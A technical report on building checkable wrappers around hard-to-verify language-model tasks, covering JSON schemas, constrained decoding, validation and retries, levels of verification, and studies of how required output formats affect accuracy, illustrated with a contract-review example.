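# Verifiable wrappers around unverifiable language-model tasks: schemas, checkable steps and human checkpoints

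## What makes a task unverifiable and what a wrapper adds

Companies use large language models for work such as judging a contract clause or summarising a case file, where no test shows that the answer is right. Engineers surround such tasks with parts they can test: a fixed output format, checks on single values, small steps with their own acceptance rules, and points where a person has to decide. Together these parts form a wrapper, the ordinary software and procedures that constrain, check, route or hold back the model's output.

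### Models, records and schemas

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed list. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token on the list, and the software running it picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole output as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the input and the tokens before it. No step compares the text with the world, so the model produces correct dates and invented ones in the same way.

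A person can find an answer in free text, but a program that enters the answer in a database needs to know where each value is. Engineers therefore ask the model for JSON, a plain-text format that pairs field names with values, as in `{"invoice_total": 1840, "currency": "EUR"}`. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a record must contain, their types and the values they may take. Engineers usually write it in a language called JSON Schema. The schema for this invoice might require a number for the total and one of three codes for the currency. The receiving program checks the record against the schema, then uses or rejects it.

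If the invoice was really for 1,480 euros, the record above still passes, because the schema describes only the shape of an answer and validation doesn't compare the answer with the invoice. This report calls an output that is schema-valid but wrong a wrong-valid output.

### One contract, three kinds of answer

Suppose someone gives a model a company's contract with a supplier, which renews automatically, and asks for the renewal date, the notice period (how far ahead the company must cancel) and the liability cap (the most the supplier must pay if it causes a loss). The model must also compute the last day to cancel and state whether the cap is acceptable. A reader can look up the first three items in the contract and use the renewal date and notice period to recompute the last day to cancel. Whether the cap is acceptable is a judgement that the reader can't check against the contract.

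The example is close to real practice. For *CUAD* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had legal experts label 510 commercial contracts for 41 kinds of clause that lawyers look for in a review, including the expiration date, the renewal term, the notice needed to stop renewal and any cap on liability. They separate finding such clauses from what they call counseling, in which an experienced lawyer assesses the risk given the client's industry, business model and tolerance for risk. Their models only tried to find the clauses. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) describes structured contract extraction as a high-volume task and compares a small, specially trained model with five leading general ones on the same output schema.

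One request can therefore mix answers that are easy to check with answers that are hard to check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of when models give in to a user who pushes a wrong answer, treats the difficulty of verification as a property of each claim rather than of the task. A lookup exposes a wrong fact, substitution into one equation exposes a wrong solution to a linear system, and an open question has no check. The contract task contains claims similar to all three, so it makes little sense to call the whole record "verified" or "unverified".

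### Why some answers resist checking

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for models, considers a task verifiable only if a program is almost certain to catch errors and to accept correct solutions. It also gives a rough test of whether a task is well specified: if two experts each write a checking program from the description, any solution that passes one program should pass the other.

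Some software work meets that standard. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the firm Theorem, wrote formal proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The property is exact: on inputs under 64 MB, in a modelled computing environment, the program exits without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A proof checker accepts or rejects each proof mechanically.

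Even formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", as Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns in its account of verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the specification and the assumptions. The contract task faces that bottleneck from the start, because nobody has yet written down what "acceptable" means.

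A task is unverifiable if, when its output is used, no practical check can show whether that output is right. This can be because people disagree about the right answer, because the answer becomes known only later, or because establishing it takes too much time or money. These reasons call for different remedies.

#### No agreed right answer

Two legal benchmarks have measured disagreement among raters. For *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025), lawyers and trained students rated how well existing contract clauses answered a drafter's request, from one to five stars. They differed significantly on the score, or on whether the clause was relevant at all, in 21% of cases. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts reviewed each excerpt of technical documentation for compliance with the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and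 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The paper calls this moderate, too low for strong conclusions, and probably a result of the subjectivity of legal judgements. A model scored against such labels is being compared with a majority or average opinion, which a competent lawyer could also fail to match.

Majumdar gives this cause a mathematical form. Let *X* be the input and *Y* the target output. *H(Y)* measures how uncertain *Y* is before anyone sees the input, and *I(X;Y)* how much of that uncertainty the input removes. Their ratio, *R\** = *I(X;Y)* / *H(Y)*, is a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed at any size, because the model has only *X* to work from. The shortfall has two parts:

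1 − *R\** = *δr* + *δu*

The term *δr* covers existing information that someone could add to the input. The term *δu* covers preferences that have no fixed value, so adding information cannot remove this term.

Much of what looks like *δu* in the liability question is probably *δr*, because the model has not seen the company's insurance policy, its estimate of the worst loss, or its house rule on caps. If the company adds a rule that the cap must at least equal a year's fees, code can handle part of the judgement by comparing two numbers. The judgement also moves to whoever sets that threshold and whoever decides when a contract deserves an exception.

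Majumdar reserves the word "unverifiable" for tasks with some *δu* and puts medical diagnosis in a better class, since more tests could in principle settle it. That distinction is little help to someone who has to act today without those tests, so the definition above depends on which checks are practical at the time of use.

#### A right answer that comes too late

Some tasks are much slower to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on such tasks and on those that are easier to check than to do, gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test for benefits to a population. Forecasts are also quick to make and slow to check. The same is partly true of the liability cap, since a loss above the cap would show that it was too low, but that loss may come years after the contract is signed, or never.

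Waiting for outcomes can show how often a system's past answers were right, but not whether its current answer is right. At the time of use, it is still possible to look for contradictions among the system's answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested whether models' answers obeyed simple logical rules on chess positions, forecasts and legal judgements, where correctness is hard to evaluate. They found that GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would move back and forth over time, which a record cannot do. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers may still all be wrong.

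#### A right answer that costs too much

The renewal date is printed in the contract, and everyone would agree on it after reading the page, but somebody has to read the page. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) describes a model that extracts one number from a particular table in each of a million PDF files. To check any of the numbers, a person must open the file, find the table and read the value, which is the entire original task. Similarly, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that when models do the checking, verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it for some kinds of task. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) includes complex healthcare and business applications among hard-to-verify tasks, where evaluation relies on human annotators or large models acting as judges and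 is slow and expensive.

Reliable labels are expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues value their dataset at over $2 million, because people reviewed each of its 9,283 pages at least four times, at an assumed $500 an hour. That is roughly $3,900 a contract. That price covers all 41 labels and a level of care that ordinary work may not need, but no purchasing department would pay close to that much to confirm three values.

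The effort of checking is also the cause that engineering can reduce most. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that preparation can make checking easier: an answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and good test cases do the same for code. If the model must return the sentence in which it found the notice period, the reviewer reads one sentence instead of forty pages. No comparable preparation shortens the wait to see whether a loss will happen, or gets two lawyers with different appetites for risk to agree.

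### What a wrapper can do

A wrapper can constrain the output, for instance through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema as the model writes. It can check the finished values with another model or with ordinary code that always gives the same result on the same input. It can divide the task into steps, each with a stated input, output and acceptance test. It can also hold the result at a checkpoint until a named person decides.

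A wrapper does not supply a right answer where one is missing. If a schema requires yes or no in the liability cap field, the model will answer yes or no for every contract, including those on which two lawyers would disagree. Checks are also sometimes wrong. A false accept is a wrong output that a check or a reviewer lets through, and labeling it "verified" can make it more dangerous than an output that nobody checked.

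For every check in a wrapper, we need to know where its ground truth comes from and what a pass guarantees. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) bases a six-level scale on these questions.

| Level | Source of the ground truth | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own declaration | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules derived from the problem's text or code | The output matches the rule |
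| L2 | An objective source independent of the model, such as known correct answers | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | A property encoded in a system that can decide it | Nothing is missing, for that one property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing, within that domain |
| L5 | A universal verifier | Impossible without restrictions |

Asking the model whether it got the notice period right is an L0 check. In Yin's view, asking a second model is still L0, because its errors are likely to resemble those of the model under test. A schema rule that the notice period must be a whole number of days is an L1 check, where the typical failure is a well-formed answer with the wrong content. Comparing the value with one that a lawyer independently took from the same contract would be an L2 check, but it would require the lawyer to do the same task as the model.

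Recomputing the last day to cancel is a weaker check than it seems. Yin classes such recomputation as L1 when there is no known correct answer to compare it with, because it verifies the calculation but not the inputs. If the model misread the notice period, the code will compute the same wrong day and report a match.

At L2 a check can show that an answer is correct, and at L3 it can also show that the answer is complete. In one of Yin's experiments, a problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, and the system proposed only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it was correct but could not reveal the missing 0. Contracts pose the same problem because, as Wang and colleagues note, a clause often depends on exceptions or definitions pages away. Code can confirm that the reported notice clause is in the contract, but this does not rule out another section that changes it. Yin holds that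 legal analysis as a whole, like medical diagnosis and fact-checking, can reach L2 at most. A formal rule can be complete over its own inputs, as the rule about a year's fees would be, but it does not check anything outside them.

The scale is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. It ranks checks by where their verdicts come from, not by how likely those verdicts are to be right, so an L2 check may be more accurate than an L3 one. The scale is also hard to apply consistently. When language models classified checking schemes from written instructions, they agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect) but much less with Yin (0.43 to 0.55), and no independent human raters have tried it.

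Yin's own trials are small, and one of them should temper expectations of wrappers. On 20 mathematics problems, a system that split, solved, checked and recombined each problem scored 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the model alone scored 20 every time. Yin attributes the losses mainly to the way the model split the problems, and the perfect baseline left no room for improvement. A medical trial on fictional cases went better. After calibration, a simple rule about missing laboratory data flagged all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct, and raised no false alarms. Three cases prove little, but they suggest that a wrapper might help by flagging unreliable answers, even if it does not produce more correct ones. Yin presents even this benefit as a hypothesis and has not measured whether it is worth any false alarms the wrapper raises.

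When an error would be expensive and no formal system can capture the property, Yin prescribes the best L2 check available, human review and a plain label of the remaining risk. The liability cap is such a case. On the same scale, a person's approval certifies only that someone authorised the decision, not that the decision is correct. If a lawyer signs off the cap, the company knows who accepted it and when, but still has to ask what the lawyer looked at before signing.

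## How a schema is enforced while the model writes

A wrapper can get a schema-valid record by letting the model write freely and validating the finished text, or by stopping the model from writing anything that breaks the schema. In the second method, called constrained decoding, the software that picks each token skips any that the schema rules out.

### From a schema to a list of legal tokens

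Constrained decoding has one step that happens before the model starts and three that repeat for every token:

1. The engine, which is the software that does the constraining, compiles the schema into rules that a program can follow character by character.
2. Given the text so far, it finds the tokens that could come next without breaking those rules.
3. It masks every other token, which means setting its probability to zero.
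4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and the software picks a token as usual.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates the second step with a schema for an object that holds a single number called `value`. At the start, the legal tokens include `{` and `{"`. Once the text reads `{"val`, `{` is no longer legal. Because the legal tokens change as the text grows, the engine has to recompute them after every token.

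The compiled rules can take the form of a finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states, each with an arrow for every character that may come next. This is enough for a flat record like the one about the contract. The automaton fails for a recursive schema, in which objects can contain objects of the same kind to any depth, because a fixed set of states can't track an unlimited number of open brackets. A context-free grammar can handle such schemas because its rules can refer to themselves and the engine keeps a stack, a list of the objects still open. OpenAI chose grammars for this reason.

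The second step is hard because JSON's rules apply to characters, and one token can hold several. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token made of two closing braces. The first brace closes an inner object, and the second is legal only if the outer object already has all its required fields, so the engine can't determine whether the token is legal without knowing what came before. Testing the whole vocabulary this way for each token the model generates would be slow.

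In 2023, Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf showed how to avoid most of that work for automata by computing in advance which tokens are legal in each state, so that each step needs only a lookup. XGrammar, a 2024 engine, did something similar for grammars. According to Cao and colleagues, it checks in advance the tokens whose legality doesn't depend on the stack, and checks only the rest while the model writes.

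Both lines of work are still in use. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, lists XGrammar and Outlines, the library that grew out of Willard and Louf's work, as the engines behind vLLM, a popular program for running open models. It also lists XGrammar as part of TensorRT-LLM, a similar program. A second version of XGrammar, released in 2026, can reuse compiled parts across schemas. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a comparison of engines on real schemas, found that constraining the output can speed up generation by 50%. An engine can save time, for example, by filling in a field name without calling the model when the schema leaves only one choice.

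### How masking turns doubt into a verdict

Let *p(t)* be the model's probability for token *t*, given the input and the text so far, and let *Z* be the total probability of all the legal tokens. The masked probability, following Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, is then

*p′(t)* = *p(t)* / *Z* if *t* is legal, and 0 if it is not.

Suppose the wrapper prompts the model to assess whether the contract's liability cap is acceptable, and the schema allows "approve", "reject" and "refer". Assume for simplicity that each answer is one token. The model's most likely answer is "unclear", which the schema doesn't allow. The allowed answers have a total probability of 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40, so the engine divides each probability by 0.40.

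| Answer | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| unclear | 0.60 | 0 |
| approve | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| reject | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| refer | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The legal answers keep their relative probabilities, so "approve" is still two and a half times as likely as "reject", but its probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.625. If the software always picks the most probable token, it writes "approve" every time. The finished record looks the same as it would if the model had originally given "approve" a probability of 0.99, so a reader can't tell from it how uncertain the model was.

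Engineers who run the model themselves could log *Z*, since a low value means the schema ruled out most of what the model was likely to write. They could also add an "unclear" option to the schema, though *PhantomFill* (2026) warns that weaker models may not use it.

In practice the prompt usually also lists the allowed answers, which moves probability onto them before the engine masks anything. Anthropic's service automatically adds an explanation of the format to the prompt. Such instructions seem to be necessary. Lee and colleagues excluded grammars without format instructions from their experiments because that setup produces incoherent text. The instructions make *Z* larger, but they don't give the model more information about the liability cap.

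### Why legal tokens can lead to an unlikely record

An engine allows a token if at least one valid ending could follow it, however unlikely the model is to write that ending. This can distort the result even when no answer is missing from the schema.

Suppose a contract has a notice period of three months, and the schema requires the period in days, as a bare number. The model gives the token `3` a probability of 0.9 and the token `90` a probability of 0.1. After `3`, it would continue with "months" 99% of the time and end the number 1% of the time. After `90`, it always ends the number. A number can begin with either token, so masking leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. The software therefore picks `3` nine times out of ten. The engine then blocks "months", and the record gives a notice period of three days.

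The alternative is to condition on the whole output being valid. Without the mask, the model would write the valid record with `3` with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the valid record with `90` with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.109, gives about 8% for `3` and 92% for `90`. Both methods produce only valid records, but masking makes `3` the more likely answer, while exact conditioning makes `90` more likely.

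The general formulas show where the difference comes from. For a valid output *x* of *n* tokens,

masking: *p(x)* / (*Z₁* × *Z₂* × … × *Zₙ*)

exact conditioning: *p(x)* / *P*(valid)

Exact conditioning divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, so their proportions don't change. Masking divides each output's probability by the values of *Z* at the steps that generated it. In the example, *Z* is 0.01 after `3` and 1 after `90`, so masking multiplies the probability of the three-day record by 100 and leaves the other unchanged.

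Park and colleagues drew attention to this distortion in 2024 and proposed a sampling method that approximates the exact distribution. Sampling from it exactly is intractable because the engine would need the total probability of all valid endings after each possible token. Later methods approximate it in other ways. Lee and colleagues found that the distortion explains only a small part of the accuracy that open models lose when they have to answer in a format. Exact conditioning also wouldn't change the probability of "approve" in the liability cap example, which stays at 0.625 because each answer is a single token.

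### What OpenAI and Anthropic guarantee

OpenAI added constrained decoding to its service in August 2024 under the name Structured Outputs. On its own test of complex schemas, a model trained to follow schemas conformed 93% of the time, and masking raised that to 100%. An older model with neither the training nor masking scored below 40%. Smaller models can gain more. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take customers' orders, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 68.7% to 100%, although only 36% of those outputs were right in substance.

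An earlier OpenAI feature, JSON mode, guarantees much less. It ensures that the text is valid JSON but doesn't check it against the schema, so `{"answer": "probably fine"}` would be accepted as the contract record. OpenAI now recommends Structured Outputs wherever a model supports it. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared a general JSON grammar with schema-specific grammars on the same open models. The general grammar produced more schema-valid records than no constraint, and the schema-specific grammars produced significantly more than the general one.

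Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a similar feature for the Claude models. Both companies accept only a subset of JSON Schema, and the subsets differ.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | None; a field can accept null instead | Up to 24 per request |
| Fields that accept more than one type, such as text or null | No separate limit | Up to 16 per request |
| Recursive schemas | Yes | No |
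| Smallest and largest value of a number | Yes, except in fine-tuned models | No |
| Length of a list | Minimum and maximum, except in fine-tuned models | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Size | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values | Internal limits on the compiled grammar, and 180 seconds to compile it |
| Order of fields in the output | As in the schema | Required fields first, then optional ones |

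Both services also require the schema to forbid extra fields. Anthropic limits each request to 20 strict tools, which are external functions whose inputs must follow a schema.

These limits affect ordinary contract work. An engineer might want one field for each of the 41 kinds of clause that Hendrycks and colleagues labelled in commercial contracts, with null for any clause that a contract lacks. That schema fits OpenAI's limits but exceeds Anthropic's limit of 16 fields with more than one type. Making the fields optional would exceed Anthropic's limit of 24 optional fields. Anthropic suggests splitting the request, or making fields required and having the model write out a default value. The default for a missing clause would have to be something like "not found", because otherwise the schema would force the model to invent a clause. A list of the clauses found, each with its name and text,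 would also fit within the limits.

The order of fields matters too, because the model writes each field after seeing only the ones before it. If a schema lists an optional "reason" before a required "decision", Anthropic's service moves the decision to the front, so the model writes its reason afterwards. Both companies probably fix the order to keep the compiled rules small. An engine that accepts any order has to track which fields the model has already written, and Cao and colleagues prove that an automaton can need at least 2ᵏ states for *k* required fields, or about a million states for 20 fields.

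Both companies document cases in which the output may break the schema. If the model refuses a request on safety grounds, the refusal replaces the record. If the output reaches its token limit, the record may be cut off. Anthropic adds that values listed in the schema can come back with different capitalization and no error. Its service also returns a refusal with the same status code as a success, so the wrapper has to check the stated reason for stopping before using the record.

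The engines behind open models have less visible gaps. Cao and colleagues gave XGrammar 305 schemas from a public collection, all of which their own compiler had rejected because of how the schemas combine alternatives. XGrammar compiled 298. For 124 of these, a limited search found at least one complete JSON text that XGrammar accepted and the original schema forbids. These were hard cases, so the rate for ordinary schemas should be much lower, but XGrammar gave no warning that it was enforcing a looser schema than the one it received. An ordinary validator would catch these errors with very little computation, so it makes sense to run one on every record, including those from a constrained model.

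Masking can also be unnecessary. *STAGE* (2026) trained a small model to turn source text into JSON, then added XGrammar, and schema validity fell by four points. The paper's explanation is that XGrammar could only remove tokens that the trained model would have got right.

### Checking afterwards and trying again

The older approach leaves the model unconstrained. The wrapper puts the schema in the prompt, validates the finished text, and asks again if validation fails. It can repeat the request unchanged, or send back the validator's error message, such as "notice_days: expected an integer, got '3 months'". As with constrained decoding, the wrapper never passes on an invalid record. But the number of attempts needed is unpredictable, so the wrapper needs a limit and a rule for what to do when it reaches that limit.

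Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, compared the two approaches on the 9,558 real schemas of JSONSchemaBench. They measured coverage, the share of schemas for which a method produces a valid output within five retries, so a schema that an engine can't handle counts as a failure. Popular constrained decoders covered as little as 50% of the schemas, while validation with error messages covered about 95% and typically took one to three seconds longer per schema.

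| Model | Method | Coverage at first attempt | Final coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Vendor's constrained mode | 50.2% | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano | Retry from scratch | 86% | 94% | 4.1 s |
| GPT-5 nano | Retry with error message | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Vendor's constrained mode | 77.9% | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retry from scratch | 91% | 97% | 3.2 s |
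| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retry with error message | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

Most of the advantage was present before any retry. GPT-5 nano, given the schema in its prompt, produced a valid record for 86% of the schemas on the first attempt, and five retries added eight points. The error messages helped less than the retries themselves, making almost no difference on simple schemas and adding five or six points over plain retries on the hardest group. On that group, GPT-5 nano reached 92.1% with error messages and 86.6% without, compared with 9.5% for the constrained mode.

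*Good-Enough Structured Generation* attributes the low coverage to both theoretical limits and engineering problems. A context-free grammar can't express everything in JSON Schema, and engines also have trouble with tokens that cross grammar boundaries and with rules that grow too large to compile. The theoretical limits look smaller than the study's poster suggests, since OpenAI's service now enforces minimum and maximum values, which the poster lists among the features a grammar can't express. Coverage also seems to be improving. The compiler by Cao and colleagues, built for models that write several tokens at once, handled 81.4% of 5,754 schemas from the same benchmark. Most of its failures came from schema features it doesn't support yet, and about a quarter came from limits on size, memory or time.

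The 50% figure is also a poor guide for writing a new schema. The benchmark consists of schemas that people wrote for other purposes, and it counts each one equally. An engineer who knows the vendor's subset can stay inside it, as the contract record does. On one group of schemas in the study, the constrained modes covered 97%, within two points of the retry methods. The case for retries is strongest for a complicated, existing schema that somebody else controls.

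How much a retry can help depends partly on why the output failed. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) classified the errors in 3,997 attempts by nine configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models that had the schema only in the prompt. The most common error was wrapping the JSON in the marks that set off a block of code in a chat window. A line of code can strip those marks, but only 48% of the 681 outputs with this error then passed. Most of the others also had a field of the wrong length. A vendor's constrained mode would remove the marks but might not fix the length, because Anthropic excludes length limits on text and OpenAI doesn't list them among the features it supports.

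The two approaches therefore work well together. The wrapper can send the vendor a simplified schema, validate the result against the full one, and retry only when the result breaks a rule the vendor doesn't enforce. Anthropic's Python tools already convert the engineer's schema to the supported subset before sending it and validate what comes back. A retry may produce a result that passes validation without making its values more accurate.

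### What happens with very large schemas

The contract record has five fields. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested schemas with up to 369. The study ran six leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents from five domains, first with the schema in the prompt and then in each vendor's constrained mode. Valid outputs fell from 107 of 210 (51%) to 77 (37%) in the constrained mode, which is meant to guarantee validity.

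The résumé schema accounts for nearly all of that drop. In prompt mode, the models produced 26 valid résumé records from 42 attempts. In constrained mode, all three vendors rejected the schema before a model wrote anything. Without the résumés, the totals are 81 valid records in prompt mode and 77 in constrained mode. Results for individual models changed much more, in both directions. On research papers, which have long lists of citations, GPT-5.2's share of correct fields rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 49.0% to zero. In constrained mode, the Claude models produced valid records only for the sports schema.

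The 369-field schema describes companies' financial filings, and no model produced a valid record for it in either mode. Each filing needs around 24,400 tokens of JSON. In prompt mode, 20 of the 42 attempts had a stray comma before a closing bracket, and 19 returned nothing. Masking should prevent stray commas, so it is surprising that the constrained mode did no better. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that the compiled grammar exceeded the vendors' limits, or that the models ran out of tokens before completing the fields the grammar required, but they did not test either explanation. The schema has far fewer fields than OpenAI's current limit of 5,000. With Anthropic, it would fail immediately if as few as 17 of its fields could be null.

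There appears to be no published retest of this schema on newer models. The nearest evidence comes from an unrelated benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026). *ExtractBench* tested 14 systems in June and July 2026 on 370 business documents. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, whose own product ranked first. Some systems still rejected documents among the 35 that came with schemas of more than 150 fields. On documents of up to ten pages, though, Gemini 3.5 Flash in its constrained mode scored 87.9% on a measure that combines the share of its values that were right with the share of expected values it found.

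On documents of more than 50 pages, its score was 27.9%. It found only about a quarter of the values it should have, though 84% of those it returned were right. Qwen3.6, an open model constrained by XGrammar, fell from 93.1% to 26.8% and also missed about three quarters of the expected values. Zhang and colleagues found that the systems were dropping whole rows from long lists. Masking can't prevent this, because a list that stops after 40 of 1,000 rows still fits the schema. A schema could set a minimum length if the vendor supports it, but someone would first have to count the document's rows.

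Claude Code, a programming agent that received the schema as text and could write and run its own scripts, scored 88.1% on the long documents. It was told to check that its output was valid JSON before stopping, which loosely resembles the retry loop, but its scripts for reading long tables probably helped more than that check. Over the whole benchmark, it cost 16.2 cents a page, compared with 1.0 cent for Gemini.

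## Whether requiring a format makes the answer worse

A required format can change an answer's content as well as its layout, because the model often has to solve the problem and follow the format in the same text. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, the same questions with and without a required format. On reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics problems, requiring a format usually lowered accuracy, and stricter formats generally lowered it further. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses for a patient, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it limited the model to the listed answers.

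Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every JSON-mode reply, so it answered before doing any working. Malformed text also contributed. Adding a schema to a prompt that already asked for JSON cut Claude 3 Haiku's score on school mathematics from 87% to 23%, and 60% of its JSON replies on that test failed to parse. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 75% to 49% with almost no parsing failures.

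Those models are now obsolete. Several studies repeated the comparison with newer models in 2026 but disagree about how large the loss is and what causes it.

### The request and the decoder

Lee and colleagues call the loss the format tax:

format tax = accuracy in free form − accuracy in the required format

Requiring a format can change the quality of an answer, for better or worse, in two ways. The prompt now asks for JSON as well as an answer, and the decoder may also mask tokens that would break the format. Running the same prompt with and without the mask separates the two effects.

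Lee and colleagues tested ten models with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and the typesetting language LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. On six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it in the decoder lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it when the format was only requested. Masking tokens that would break the format raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free form.

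Among the closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly higher on average when asked for a format than in free form, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Enforcing JSON lowered the three newer models' scores little or not at all. But enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that it was trained to produce structured output only in JSON.

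Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about the cause after testing three open models on 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set, with five runs each.

| Model | Accuracy in free form | Points lost to request | Points lost to decoder | Format tax with JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | −4.2 | 1.2 | −3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | −5.7 | 4.4 | −1.3 |
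| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 3.4 | 25.3 | 28.7 |

Verma concludes that the tax comes from the decoder. But by the definition above, only Llama had a tax, since the other two models scored higher with enforced JSON than in free form. Their losses from the decoder, one of which Verma describes as noisy, are also not far from the 1.6 points that Lee and colleagues found. The disagreement about the decoder therefore comes mostly from one old model. Verma calls some models "grammar-fragile", which describes the Llama result but doesn't explain it.

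The newest direct test, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It tested a range of open models, keeping the prompt and required format fixed and switching only the masking on and off. Masking matched or improved accuracy throughout. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Verma's Llama, rose from 42.1% to 71.8% on GSM8K. Much of that gain probably comes from the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues mark a reply wrong if it departs from the format at all, even if it is correct JSON inside a code block, and only 59% of this model's unmasked replies parsed. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, searched malformed replies for the answer and gave credit for it.

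Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking can raise the right answer's probability but never lower it, if the prompt and the model's working are fixed and the schema allows that answer. This is because masking divides the answer's probability at each step by the *Z* from the previous section, which never exceeds 1.

The proof counts an answer as right only if it is also in the required format. In the previous section's notice period example, masking left the correct "90" at 10%, so accuracy by this measure didn't change. But masking also turned "3 months", which a person would have understood, into a notice period of three days.

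### Hard problems and long forms

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that how much a required format worsens answers depends on how close the model already is to its limits. Fan gave four models 100 of the hardest problems from a competition mathematics collection. The models either answered freely or filled in a large JSON form with fields for understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer.

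Long instructions might lower accuracy by themselves, so Fan added a matched-prose control, a prompt that asked for the same content in similar detail but let the model write ordinary prose. The gap between the prose and JSON scores should then be the effect of the format alone.

| Model | Free form | Matched prose | JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
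| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On the much easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points.

Most of Haiku's loss came from truncation. 49% of its JSON replies hit the 2,048-token limit, and nearly all of those had wrong answers. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%, and its loss shrank from 36.2 points to 4.7. This also weakens the prose control for Haiku, because Fan raised the limit only for JSON, and Haiku's JSON score then exceeded its prose score. GPT-4o mini is better evidence for a real format effect, because none of its replies hit the original limit and the higher one barely helped.

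Verma had the same problem with free-form answers. Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% on them in a first run, although it normally scores about 92%. Verma had left its thinking mode on, so the model wrote long reasoning before its answer and ran out of tokens.

The size of the schema also affected scores. With a short schema that included one reasoning field, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o mini 58.3%, about as well as in free form or better. A schema with only an answer field cut GPT-4o's score from 56% to 17% because it left no room to work through the problem. Forcing GPT-4o mini to answer through a tool call without any working cut its score from 60% to 10%.

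Fan's result for Sonnet is less certain than it looks in the table. Sonnet scored 93% with the large form in the original batch, but 60% and 63% in a later check. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service, because Sonnet's other scores were stable, but has no direct evidence of such a change.

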